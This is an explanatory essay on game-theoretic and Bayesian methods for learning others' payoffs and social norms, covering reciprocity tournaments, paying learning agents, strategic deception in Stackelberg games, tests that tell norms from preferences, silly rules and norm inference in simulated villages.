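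To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob needs to know what she believed about him, and this brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by having each group of players keep track of the beliefs that follow from what its members have all seen. This works well if they really have seen the same things, but in simulations where players met only once and watched everyone else's meetings, selfish players took over once observers misread 7.5 per cent of actions.

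The main tests were evolutionary tournaments, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In one set, the costs, benefits and options changed at every meeting, so fixed rules such as tit-for-tat couldn't play. Reciprocators became the most common type once pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings, they beat selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of actions were mistakes.

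The other set used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where fixed rules can compete. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The other rules included a generous tit-for-tat, Forgiver, an extortionate strategy and constant defection. Without the Reciprocator, constant defection won in most conditions. Among the cooperative rules, win-stay-lose-shift did best when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver did best when they took turns. Cooperation collapsed once mistakes exceeded about 10 per cent. When the Reciprocator was included, it became the most common strategy in nearly every condition, and it survived two to three times as many mistakes. The Reciprocator weighs an accidental defection against everything else the partner has done, whereas tit-for-tat reacts to it exactly as it would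 to a deliberate one.

The Reciprocator also had an advantage that a newcomer would lack. Its prior included every type of rival in the tournament, so the true type was always among the possibilities it considered, as in Kang's theorem. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the results held up when they varied the prior weight on fellow Reciprocators, but this does not test how the Reciprocator would do against a type missing from its prior.

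### Paying to find out

Someone outside the game can learn the players' payoffs by paying them. The town could find out what a crossing is worth to a driver by offering a payment for waiting and raising it until the driver waits. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* why this simple method fails with agents that learn from experience. These agents respond to the whole history of payments, so a driver who has had months of good crossings may keep crossing long after waiting starts to pay better.

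Zhang and colleagues turn the problem into a contest between the agent and a *principal*, the person who pays. After each round, the principal updates the list of payments *p* according to

*p*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*p*ₜ − η*x*ₜ],

where *x*ₜ gives the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, η is a small step size, and Π adjusts the result so that the payments stay within limits and add up to a fixed total. The payment for whatever the agent has just done goes down, and the others go up. The agent follows the money and the principal keeps moving it. On average, the payments approach the point where they exactly cancel the agent's preferences.

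Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and crossing is worth 0.6 more to a driver than waiting. With two actions, the payments add up to 2, so their averages approach 0.7 for crossing and 1.3 for waiting. The difference between these averages, 0.6, is the extra value of crossing.

This works for any agent with low regret, the same assumption used earlier for advertisers who never settle on a bid. For one agent with *m* actions, it takes at most on the order of (*m*³ + *C*²*m*²)/ε² rounds, where ε is the permitted error and *C* measures how much regret the agent may have.

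With several agents, the principal studies one at a time. It tells each of the others which action to take and pays them 2 for obeying, which is more than they could gain by disobeying. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. For 20 drivers with two actions each, there are about half a million combinations per driver. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any method, the number of rounds must rise at least roughly in proportion to the number of combinations.

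Payments reveal much more than passive observation does. Drivers who obey a simple traffic light show only that they don't dislike crossing alone and don't enjoy collisions. A principal could measure both the gain of 2 and the loss of 6, because money supplies a unit and the principal can create situations that the drivers would normally avoid. Creating those situations would be dangerous at the bridge. To measure the loss from a collision, the principal would pay the southbound driver to go, and then adjust the northbound driver's payments until going and waiting were equally attractive. At that point the northbound driver would go about half the time, so the two drivers would meet head-on in about half of those rounds.

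Even unlimited payments can't reveal the part of a driver's payoff that depends only on what others do, such as the pleasure of having others give way.

### When the subject knows about the study

A low-regret agent accepts payments that are worth taking. An agent that turns down good payments to mislead the principal has high regret, so the guarantee no longer applies. People who know they are being studied can have good reason to mislead in this way, which is the main objection to learning payoffs from anyone the results will affect.

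Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas. A poacher knows how often the ranger patrols each area and chooses one to attack. A successful attack is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2 to a type A poacher, and 1 in either area to a type B poacher. Both types get −1 if the ranger catches them. The ranger gets −1 from a successful attack, 1 from a capture in area 1 and 0.99 from a capture in area 2.

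Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. By the usual convention, the poacher breaks ties in the ranger's favor, so the poacher attacks area 1 and the ranger earns 1/2 on average. Against type B, the ranger should divide the time equally between the two areas, and earns 0.

The ranger can tell the types apart by patrolling area 1 for 60 per cent of the time, since type A will attack area 1 and type B will attack area 2. But a type A poacher who recognises the test can attack area 2 instead. The ranger then concludes that the poacher is type B and divides the time equally between the areas, so an attack on area 1 is now worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to the poacher instead of 0. The ranger's payoff falls from 1/2 to 0.

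Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that the learner does even worse if the person being studied can imitate any payoffs. In their example, which amounts to bargaining, one player offers to divide 1 unit, and the other can accept or take an outside option worth 0.1. An honest responder gets 0.1, but one who consistently acts as if the outside option were worth 0.95 gets 0.95, leaving the proposer with 0.05 instead of 0.9. They prove that the responder can efficiently compute a best or nearly best lie in any game.

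Consistency checks catch only crude lies. Real payoffs produce orderly patterns of response, so a player who improvises false responses may give one that no payoff matrix could explain. But a player who picks a false matrix and always responds according to it passes every such check.

A better response is to give the poacher a reason to be honest. In the poaching example, Gan and colleagues have the ranger announce in advance how it will treat each apparent type. If the poacher appears to be type B, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B prefers to attack area 2. A type A poacher pretending to be type B must then attack area 2 as well, for a payoff of −1/3, and so does better by being honest. If the two types are equally common, the ranger's average payoff is 0.2475, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception. This depends on the poacher continuing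 to act like the type it imitates. A poacher who passes as type B and then attacks area 1 still gets about 1, at least until the ranger notices.

Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable if there are few types, or if the ranger can randomise between responses and considers only policies under which no type gains by lying.

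The ranger can also design the test so that a poacher loses by cheating during it. During the test, a type A poacher earns 0.6 a day by attacking area 1 and −0.2 by attacking area 2, so the poacher loses 0.8 a day by pretending. After the test, the lie gains the poacher 1 a day. Lying is therefore worthwhile only if the ranger relies on the result for more than four-fifths as long as the test lasted, and the poacher has little to gain from it if the ranger never stops testing.

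Deception doesn't always hurt the person deceived. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one player commits to an action first. If the second player acts as though they enjoy mutual cooperation, the first can safely cooperate, and both get −1 instead of −2.

The town at the bridge is harder to mislead than the ranger, because it sets one fine for thousands of drivers. A driver who waits at an empty bridge to make crossings look worthless loses 2 each time and hardly changes the town's estimate. The drivers would have to pretend together to change it noticeably, and each of them would gain by driving across instead.

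## What a norm is and how to tell it from a preference

The drivers could keep up that pretence by hooting at anyone who crossed. They would then have a norm against crossing, and a town that recorded only who crossed would conclude that crossing was worth nothing to them. The methods described so far can lead to this mistake because they explain what people do by what they want.

A *norm* is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not. Norms are usually backed by *sanctions*, which are penalties or signs of disapproval that follow a violation but do not make it impossible. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) represents a norm as a function that takes the history of an agent's situations and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation.

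Their norms come in two forms. A *prohibition* names actions and a result they must not bring about. In their simulated world, for example, agents may not step onto a square that has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory. An *obligation* has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, an agent in the role of cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps. The two forms differ mostly in wording, since the cleaner's obligation could also be written as "don't leave the river dirty for more than 20 steps".

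### Equilibria, expectations and classifications

One tradition treats norms as equilibria of repeated interaction. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) lists Lewis, Binmore, Young and Gintis among its followers. At the bridge, "southbound traffic goes first" would be such a norm, because a northbound driver who expects others to follow it does best by waiting. Nobody needs a motive beyond the payoffs in the table. An observer who takes this view should check whether each person's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's.

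The philosopher Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, explains norms by people's expectations. A rule is a social norm if enough people know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow it too. Some people also need to believe that others may punish them. The rule must apply where self-interest conflicts with a joint gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Bicchieri's model, the norm changes the players' utilities:

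*U*ᵢ = π*ᵢ* − *k*ᵢ*L*,

where π*ᵢ* is player *i*'s original payoff, *L* is the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone but the violator, and *k*ᵢ is how much player *i* minds violations.

Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A lone defection reduces the cooperator's payoff by 2. If *k* is 2 for both players, the defector's utility falls from 4 to 0 and the cooperator's from 0 to −4. Cooperating is now the best response to cooperation, but defecting is still the best response to defection. A player should therefore cooperate only if the probability that the other will cooperate is above 5/7. An observer needs to know what people expect of each other, because cooperation can collapse when expectations change even if *k* stays the same.

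*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) builds on a third approach, from Hadfield and Weingast's work on law. In this approach, a group has a set of rules that everybody knows. Each rule classifies actions as violations or non-violations, and ordinary members punish the violations. The observer should therefore watch what bystanders do when someone breaks a rule.

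These accounts are compatible. When people follow one of Bicchieri's norms, for example, they are in equilibrium in the changed game. The definition at the start of this section is closest to Hadfield and Weingast's, because it doesn't make a norm's existence depend on private motives that an observer may never discover. *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) gives another reason to treat norms as social facts: they often outlast the preferences of the individuals who follow them.

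### Four tests

A pattern of behaviour that looks like a norm may be something else. It may be a *preference*, if people like the result, or a *habit*, such as brushing one's teeth, which meets a person's own needs whatever others do. It may be a *convention*, if people follow it because they expect others to, nobody gains by departing from it alone, and a different pattern would also have worked. It may also result from a *physical constraint* that makes the alternative impossible.

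| Alternative explanation | Test | Result that points to a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Action against apparent self-interest | People keep to the pattern when breaking it would pay |
| Habit | Sanctions | Others blame a person who departs from it |
| Convention | Enforcement stops | People begin to break it |
| Physical constraint | Variation between communities | Others in the same conditions behave differently |

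The self-interest test can misclassify kindness as a norm. Bicchieri suggests telling them apart by taking someone who usually cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and offering them a choice between exploiting the other player and being exploited. A kind person will accept being exploited if they lose little by it. A person who cooperates only because of a norm has no reason to accept it, since the other player won't be cooperating.

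The sanctions test works because people who break a shared habit surprise others but aren't blamed for it. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri (2017) recalls computing students at Carnegie Mellon University who walked through the snow in T-shirts and flip-flops. Other people thought they were odd and kept wearing their own coats.

Conventions usually survive without enforcement. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in September 1967, the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right. But some norms also survive without enforcement. Someone who first refrains from smoking in public places for fear of a reprimand may later refrain there even when alone. Ross and colleagues suspect that such commitment is limited, and that hardly anyone would keep following a burdensome norm if they expected nobody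 else to. If a pattern collapses when enforcement stops, that is good evidence that it wasn't just a convention, but a pattern that survives could still be a norm.

Variation between communities can be a misleading sign of a norm. Female chimpanzees that move to a new group adopt its technique for cracking nuts, but Gonzalez-Cabrera thinks copying explains this better than norms do. Bicchieri notes that all known societies have rules against killing close relatives, so a test based on variation would miss one of the strongest norms.

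### Hard cases

Waiting on red at the simple traffic light is a convention because drivers would do it even without police enforcement, to avoid a crash. It is also a norm, because other drivers blame anyone who runs a red light and puts them in danger. The norm changes what drivers do only when self-interest favours breaking it. If the light is red at both ends 80 per cent of the time, running it is in a driver's interest, so a driver who still waits is probably following a norm or avoiding a fine. A town that assumed such drivers waited out of self-interest would overestimate how much they stand to lose in a crash.

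Suppose a village forbids people to enter the river when it is dirty, but the cleaners always get there before it becomes dirty. Nobody has ever had the chance to enter a dirty river. Oldenburg and Tan's function would return 0 for every villager on every day, and it would do the same if the rule required people to jump into dirty water. If the cleaners have a duty to start work at 30 per cent pollution but always start at 25 per cent, an observer couldn't detect that duty either. The observer should count only the occasions on which a rule applied, and here there would be none unless the river were left uncleaned for a while.

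When a norm is hard to fulfil, people may avoid the situations where it applies, and it can then seem not to exist. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with, and mended leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would later have to repay. An observer who counted acts of sharing would find no norm, but the Ik would have had no reason to hide if they hadn't recognised a duty to share and repay.

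People may also break a rule in private and punish violations in public. Bicchieri's example is a norm against sex before marriage. If people take precautions, few pregnancies reveal what they do, and everyone may keep believing that most others comply. The rule is still a norm because everyone treats the behaviour as a violation, and their efforts to hide it are evidence of that. Bicchieri suggests that such norms may decay very quickly once people learn how common violations are.

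### "They don't want to" or "they may not"

The general argument that behaviour alone can't distinguish a norm from a preference goes like this:

1. If nobody wants to do something, nobody does it.
2. If people want to do it but a norm forbids it, and everyone complies, nobody does it either.
3. If everyone complies, there are no violations to punish, so an observer sees no sanctions in either case.
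4. An observer can tell two explanations apart from behaviour only if they predict different behaviour.
5. Therefore, when compliance is complete, behaviour alone can't show whether people don't want to do something or may not do it.

Oldenburg and Tan's model subtracts a penalty for violating a norm from the agent's ordinary payoff. If crossing is worth 2 to a driver and the penalty is 3, the driver acts as though crossing were worth −1. A driver who follows no norm but slightly dislikes crossing, valuing it at −1, behaves in exactly the same way.

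The argument is valid, but its second premise requires perfect compliance and an observer with no evidence about what people want. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, point out that norms are shared across people, while desires belong to individuals. One diner who carries a tray across a cafeteria may enjoy being tidy, but if twenty diners with different tastes all do it, a norm becomes more plausible. Algorithms for inferring norms rely on this difference. Comparing people doesn't help separate a norm from a preference when everyone has the same preference, such as avoiding head-on collisions.

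### Do sanctions break the tie?

Tan and Ong told 200 people in the United States about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and another diner who tells the first to take it back, along with a similar scene about littering. Different groups judged how likely it was that a norm existed, what each character wanted and what each would do. People thought a norm was less likely after learning of the violation, and more likely again after learning that someone objected.

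Seeing someone object also made them think the objector personally wanted the tray returned. A complaint doesn't prove there is a norm, because people also complain when they don't get their way. The reactions of people with nothing at stake are better evidence, and so is the offender's response, since someone who apologises or makes excuses has usually accepted that there was a rule.

People can also dislike something without feeling entitled to punish it. Bicchieri compares two ways of buying a place in a queue. If a newcomer pays the first person to let them in ahead, everyone behind waits longer and feels entitled to protest. If someone at the back pays the first person to swap places, nobody else waits longer. Many people still find this objectionable, but usually don't think they have a right to complain.

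The absence of sanctions is weaker evidence than their presence. When everyone follows a norm, there is nobody to punish, and Bicchieri adds that people may not enforce a social norm at all. As in the earlier traffic light example, mistakes help tell a norm from a preference. If a driver absent-mindedly crosses out of turn and the others hoot, they have a rule about taking turns. If they just brake and drive on, they may have been waiting only for their own safety.

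### Important rules and silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *important* if following it directly gives other people a material payoff, and *silly* if it doesn't. Speed limits are important rules because they make accidents less likely, while a dress code is a silly rule. The word "silly" isn't a judgement on what the rule means to those who follow it.

The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine arrows. They shot most of their game with shotguns. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him, which is the best evidence that these practices are rules and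 not just habits. An observer who copied only the steps that help an arrow fly would break the Awá's rules.

The paper uses a model to suggest why a group might benefit from such rules. Each of the group's 100 members either is or isn't a punisher. Members meet in random pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they will punish. Any member can leave the group for good and get 0 from then on.

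Even if signalling is free, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and nobody knows the true share. Members estimate it as α/(α + β), where α and β are running counts of punishers and non-punishers that start from values representing the members' prior beliefs. Silly interactions add to the counts with nothing at stake. They are additional to the important ones, so if 90 per cent of interactions are silly, a member meets ten people for each important interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free and nearly all interactions are silly, members lose almost nothing by being uncertain about the share of punishers.

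They then simulated 1,000 groups in each of several conditions. In the first, 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was confident of this, with starting counts of 30 and 20. Silly rules only did harm here. When signalling lowered a punisher's payoff by 0.02 each time, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. A member is the victim in half of the important interactions and gains 0.2 on average each time, or 0.1 per important interaction. If 90 per cent of interactions are silly, only one in ten is important, so a punisher loses 0.02 ten times, or 0.2 in total, for each gain of 0.1.

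In the second condition, 60 per cent of members were still punishers, but members had lost confidence in that estimate, with starting counts of 1.2 for punishers and 0.8 for non-punishers. Meeting one non-punisher cuts such a member's estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, whereas a confident member's estimate falls only to 59. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and 90 per cent of interactions were silly, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

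In the third condition, the share of punishers really had fallen to 40 per cent, so members were better off leaving. Most groups with many silly rules broke up within a few time steps, while the others took much longer.

The same reasoning applies to newcomers. Suppose drivers at the bridge are supposed to wave when someone lets them through. If a newcomer forgets to wave and other drivers hoot, the newcomer learns, without risking a crash, that people here enforce their rules. This works only if the same people enforce both silly and important rules. A newcomer to a village that mocks bright feathers but ignores theft would gain false confidence. The simulated members also know all the rules from the start, so the model explains how people might learn whether others enforce the rules, but not how they learn what the rules are. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis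 of norms*, describes a later experiment with learning agents in which silly rules seemed to help by giving agents practice at enforcement.

One objection to silly rules is that they waste effort, as the first condition shows. The model probably understates this waste, because only outsiders have to comply. Members give up some payoff to signal that they will punish, but nobody bears a burden comparable to making arrows for four hours a day.

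Visible enforcement can also sustain a bad order. In the model, anyone can leave a group and get 0, so groups break up when membership stops being worthwhile. Real people often can't leave. Ross and colleagues discuss cases, described by Kuran, in which norms that nobody prefers survive because people hide their views for fear of shame or the secret police. If everyone in such a society obeys a dress code, each person may take the others' obedience as a sign that they support it.

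Bicchieri gives figures for female genital cutting that suggest a practice can be much more common than support for it. In Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had been cut, but only 11.1 per cent supported the practice. The surveys covered women's own attitudes but not what they thought others expected, so they can't show whether mistaken beliefs about other people's support kept the practice going.

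Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that an AI system that can't follow every rule give up the silly ones first. They leave open whether it should help enforce silly rules. Enforcing them might make them more rigid and less useful as signals. But if many machines ignored them, people would have fewer chances to see whether their neighbours still enforce the rules that matter.

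## Inferring a community's norms from what its members do

A driver who hears others hoot at someone for forgetting to wave learns that people there enforce their rules, but still has to work out the other rules. Oldenburg and Tan treat this as Bayesian updating. In their model, a newcomer assumes that everybody follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests, and looks for the norms that best explain what people do.

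The setting is a *norm-augmented Markov game*. This is a Markov game in which each agent also has a belief P(ν) in every candidate norm ν, and a cost *C*(ν) that measures how much the agent minds violating it. The belief is the probability that all the agents comply with the norm at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small tolerance. If ν(*h*) is 1 when the history *h* violates the norm and 0 when it doesn't, the agent's payoff *R* becomes

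*R*′ = *R* − Σ P(ν) *C*(ν) ν(*h*),

where the sum runs over all the candidate norms. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and taking it may violate a norm with a cost of 1. A villager who is 60 per cent sure of the norm expects 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from taking the apple, and takes it. With a cost of 2, the expected payoff is −0.2, and the villager leaves the apple alone.

Shared beliefs about norms can coordinate agents as a traffic light does. Oldenburg and Tan call the result a *normative equilibrium*, in which the agents hold the same beliefs about the norms, expect to comply with them at least 1 − ε of the time, and can't gain by changing their own policies.

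The idea was tested in a simulated village built on Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent environments from Google DeepMind. Villagers get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each villager has some land and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", so a norm can depend on who owns a square or on a villager's role.

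### One update with numbers

To judge a candidate norm, the newcomer has to predict how the villagers would behave if the norm were in force, so it plans as if it were in their place. A prohibition is easy to include in the plan because it only lowers the payoff of the forbidden action. An obligation may take many steps to fulfil, so when one is triggered, the simulated villagers stop collecting apples and plan the quickest way to fulfil it, which earns them a payoff of 1 in the planner. If they have several obligations, they deal with them in the order in which they arose.

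Planning under a candidate norm gives each action a value. The newcomer converts these values into probabilities using the quantal response formula with λ = 1, then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in that norm.

Suppose a villager is standing next to an apple on someone else's land and can take it or walk away. The newcomer is considering a rule against taking other people's apples, with a violation cost of 1. The values below ignore what happens later.

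| | If the rule exists | If there is no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking the apple | 1 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.01 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| Value of walking away | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Probability of walking away | 50% | 27% |

The villager walks away. This is 1.86 times as likely if the rule exists, so the newcomer's belief in the rule rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. After ten such refusals in a row it reaches 96 per cent, above the 95 per cent at which the newcomer adopts a norm. If the villager had taken the apple, the belief would have fallen only to 3.5 per cent. A violation isn't very surprising even if the rule exists, because with a cost of 1, someone who accepts the rule is indifferent between obeying it and eating the apple.

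The method assumes that the newcomer already knows how much people value apples, which avoids the difficulty of telling a norm from a preference.

### Three hundred steps of watching

In the first experiment, three experienced villagers, one in each role, followed five norms with complete confidence. A newcomer with a list of 68 candidate norms watched them for 300 steps. The list contained 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, some of them strange, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times.

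On average, the newcomer adopted 83% of the real norms (*recall*), but only 32% of the norms it adopted were real (*precision*).

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | Real norms adopted (of 5) | False norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Watching more led the newcomer to believe in more false norms. When the villagers followed only one norm, precision fell to 0.06, but the number of false norms, calculated the same way, was again about nine. The newcomer was also badly overconfident. If it adopts only norms it is at least 95 per cent sure of, no more than one in twenty should be false, but two in three were.

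Oldenburg and Tan point out that programs which learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps. The comparison favors their newcomer, which starts with a list that includes the correct norms, a model of the village and knowledge of what villagers want. But learning the norms in 300 steps is still very fast.

The newcomer did worst on the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, ending with an average belief of only about 0.4 that it existed. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the village to hand over the apples, and often failed. The newcomer usually concluded from this that there was no such obligation. People make allowances when an obligation is hard to fulfil, but the newcomer's belief update cannot account for that difficulty.

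### Where the false norms came from

Some of the false norms follow from real ones. If villagers never take an apple with fewer than three others around it, they also never take one with fewer than two. The second rule counts as an error in the table, but it does no harm to a newcomer who also believes the first.

Other inferred rules describe coincidences. The newcomer often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, but the cleaners never let it get that dirty. A rule that never applies shouldn't gain any support from a one-step update like the one above, because people would make the same choice with or without it. But the planner looks up to 20 steps ahead, so such a rule may affect the predicted value of actions people take long before the river gets that dirty. If the cleaners stopped work, a newcomer who believed this rule would stand still when the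 village needed help.

The method also makes overlapping rules look more certain than they are, because it updates each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one that could exist. Oldenburg and Tan use this *mean-field approximation* because 68 candidate norms give about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, far too many to check.

Suppose two rules, each with a starting probability of 5 per cent, would both explain why a villager leaves an apple alone. If the newcomer updates its belief in each rule separately, it will be 96 per cent sure of each after ten refusals. If it considers the rules jointly, and breaking both at once is no worse than breaking one, it should be 98 per cent sure that at least one exists but only about 50 per cent sure of each, because either rule alone would explain the refusals. It would then adopt neither until it saw a case that distinguished them.

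### When the newcomers join in

The second experiment compared villages with all five norms and villages with none. Total payoff kept rising and few apple fields dried up in villages with the norms, while fields dried up quickly in villages without them. The duty to clean the river helped most. A ban on picking from sparse orchards had little effect, perhaps because nobody could eat the apples it saved. In this experiment, three of the four villagers already knew the norms, so it is better evidence that the norms suited the village than that learning them worked.

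The third experiment tested whether norms persist after the villagers who hold them die. The village had six members, two in each role, and at first three of them knew the norms. When a villager died, a new one with the same role and almost no belief in any norm replaced it. Every ten steps, each villager drew a set of norms at random, with probabilities given by its beliefs, and followed it until the next draw, instead of waiting until it was 95 per cent sure as before.

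The ban on taking too many apples survived even when villagers lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out, and a lifespan of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this. This is partly because everyone follows the ban, so a new villager can learn it from five others, but only one other villager has the same role and therefore the same duties.

Random draws made the forgetting worse. A villager who is 80 per cent sure of a prohibition obeys it about 80 per cent of the time. But a villager equally sure of a duty that spans three draws completes it only about half the time (0.8³), because he abandons the job if any one draw leaves it out. Others then see the duty neglected and lose confidence in it, so they neglect it more often themselves. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the forgetting came from this feature of the simulation and how much would happen with real obligations.

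In the fourth experiment, no villager knew any norms at the start. Three villagers, one in each role, drew norms from their weak beliefs every 15 steps and watched one another, and norms still emerged. The average belief in the most successful norms rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply, which means that some villagers adopted a norm before all of them did. The geometric mean is high only when every villager's belief is strong. For example, beliefs of 95, 95 and 5 per cent have an ordinary average of 65 per cent but a geometric mean of 36 per cent.

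Many of the norms were useless. A duty for egalitarians to clean the river appeared in about 60 per cent of runs, but so did the ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The ban on moving while facing east appeared in nearly half. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the villagers' built-in dislike of violating norms, which sustains a pointless rule once they believe in it. The way villagers interpret each other must also contribute. When a villager tries out a rule that it thinks is only 5 per cent likely to exist, the others assume the villager knows it is a rule. They become more inclined to follow it, and the first villager then takes their behaviour as confirmation.

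### Does everybody share the norms?

That misreading arises because the newcomer assumes that all the others know the norms and that the norms are the same for everyone. This assumption makes the method practical, because the newcomer can pool evidence from all the villagers and doesn't have to estimate what each one believes about the rules or thinks the others believe.

Pooling the villagers' choices gives the wrong answer in a divided village. Suppose half the villagers never take apples from other people's land and the other half always do, and the newcomer sees 25 choices from each half. With the numbers in the earlier table, each refusal multiplies the odds of a rule by 1.86 and each apple taken multiplies them by 0.68, so one of each multiplies them by about 1.27. After 25 of each, the newcomer is 95 per cent sure of a rule that it has seen people break half the time. Too few people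 comply for the norm to be in force under the game's definition, but the update doesn't account for the rate of compliance.

If the violation cost is 3 instead of 1, the same evidence makes the newcomer certain that there is no rule, because a refusal now multiplies the odds by 3.3 but an apple taken multiplies them by 0.16. Whether it concludes that everyone shares the rule or that nobody has it depends on how much it thinks people mind breaking rules. It can't reach the correct conclusion, that two groups live by different rules, because that isn't one of the hypotheses it considers.

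The method can handle groups with different norms if the groups are visibly different. It can infer separate duties for cleaners and farmers, for example, because its candidate norms can refer to those roles. It would fail with, say, two religious communities whose members look alike.

### Evidence from routes and reprimands

An earlier method, which Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, gets more information from each observation. They consider travellers on a network of 35 places, with norms such as "never visit place 12" or "after place 3, don't go straight to place 7". Like Oldenburg and Tan, they compare each norm separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms, and they use two kinds of evidence to do so.

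One source of evidence is the route a traveller takes. The observer knows the traveller's destination and which routes lead there, and assumes that a compliant traveller picks at random from the permitted ones. If there are ten routes and a norm would permit only four, each of those four is 2.5 times as likely to be chosen under the norm as it would be without it. Seeing a traveller take one of them raises the odds that the norm exists by the same factor, or slightly less if travellers sometimes ignore norms.

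The observer also learns from reprimands. In the experiments, people notice 99 per cent of violations and punish 99 per cent of those they notice, while 1 per cent of steps bring an unwarranted punishment. A reprimand just after a step that would violate a norm makes that norm about 98 times as likely. If the step goes unpunished, the norm becomes about 50 times less likely. These factors are much larger than the 1.86 for an apple left alone, but only because the observer assumes that almost every violation is punished.

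Cranefield and colleagues also measure success by behaviour. Their precision is the share of the learner's routes that comply with the real norms, and their recall is the share of permitted routes that the learner's inferred norms also allow. A redundant norm therefore doesn't count as a mistake. Seven norms were in force, and the learner followed the 18 it considered most likely. The table shows the averages after 20 journeys.

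| Chance that a traveller ignores the norms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

Even when every traveller ignored the norms, the learner could infer a good deal from the reprimands, but about a third of its routes broke a real norm. In the first condition, precision was already 63 per cent after one journey, so nearly all the later improvement was in recall.

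Two older methods did much worse. One looks for patterns in what comes before a reprimand. The other, from Oren and Meneguzzi's *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2013), looks for places that people always visit or always avoid. After 20 journeys, neither had a recall above about 5 per cent in any condition, because they inferred so many norms that they ruled out almost every legal route. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the test used the kinds of norm their own method was designed to express, which may have disadvantaged the other two.

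The methods above all need a list of possible norms. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate norms of any length. Each extra clause lowers a norm's starting probability, so the method ranks a short rule above a longer one that explains the same behaviour. It also scores whole expressions, such as an obligation together with an exception to it, which helps with the overlapping rules that confused Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer. The program can't examine every expression, so it randomly changes one expression at a time and tends to keep the changes that improve the explanation.

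The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks. The true norm obliged the robot to put a block in zone 2 if the previous move had put a red block in zone 1, and permitted it to put square blocks in zone 3. The true norm or an equivalent was the best explanation as long as the robot ignored the norm in no more than a quarter of its tasks. With more violations, the hypothesis that there was no norm sometimes fitted better. The method found good candidates, but its estimates of their probabilities were unreliable because separate runs of the search didn't settle on the same distribution.

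### Constraints instead of norms

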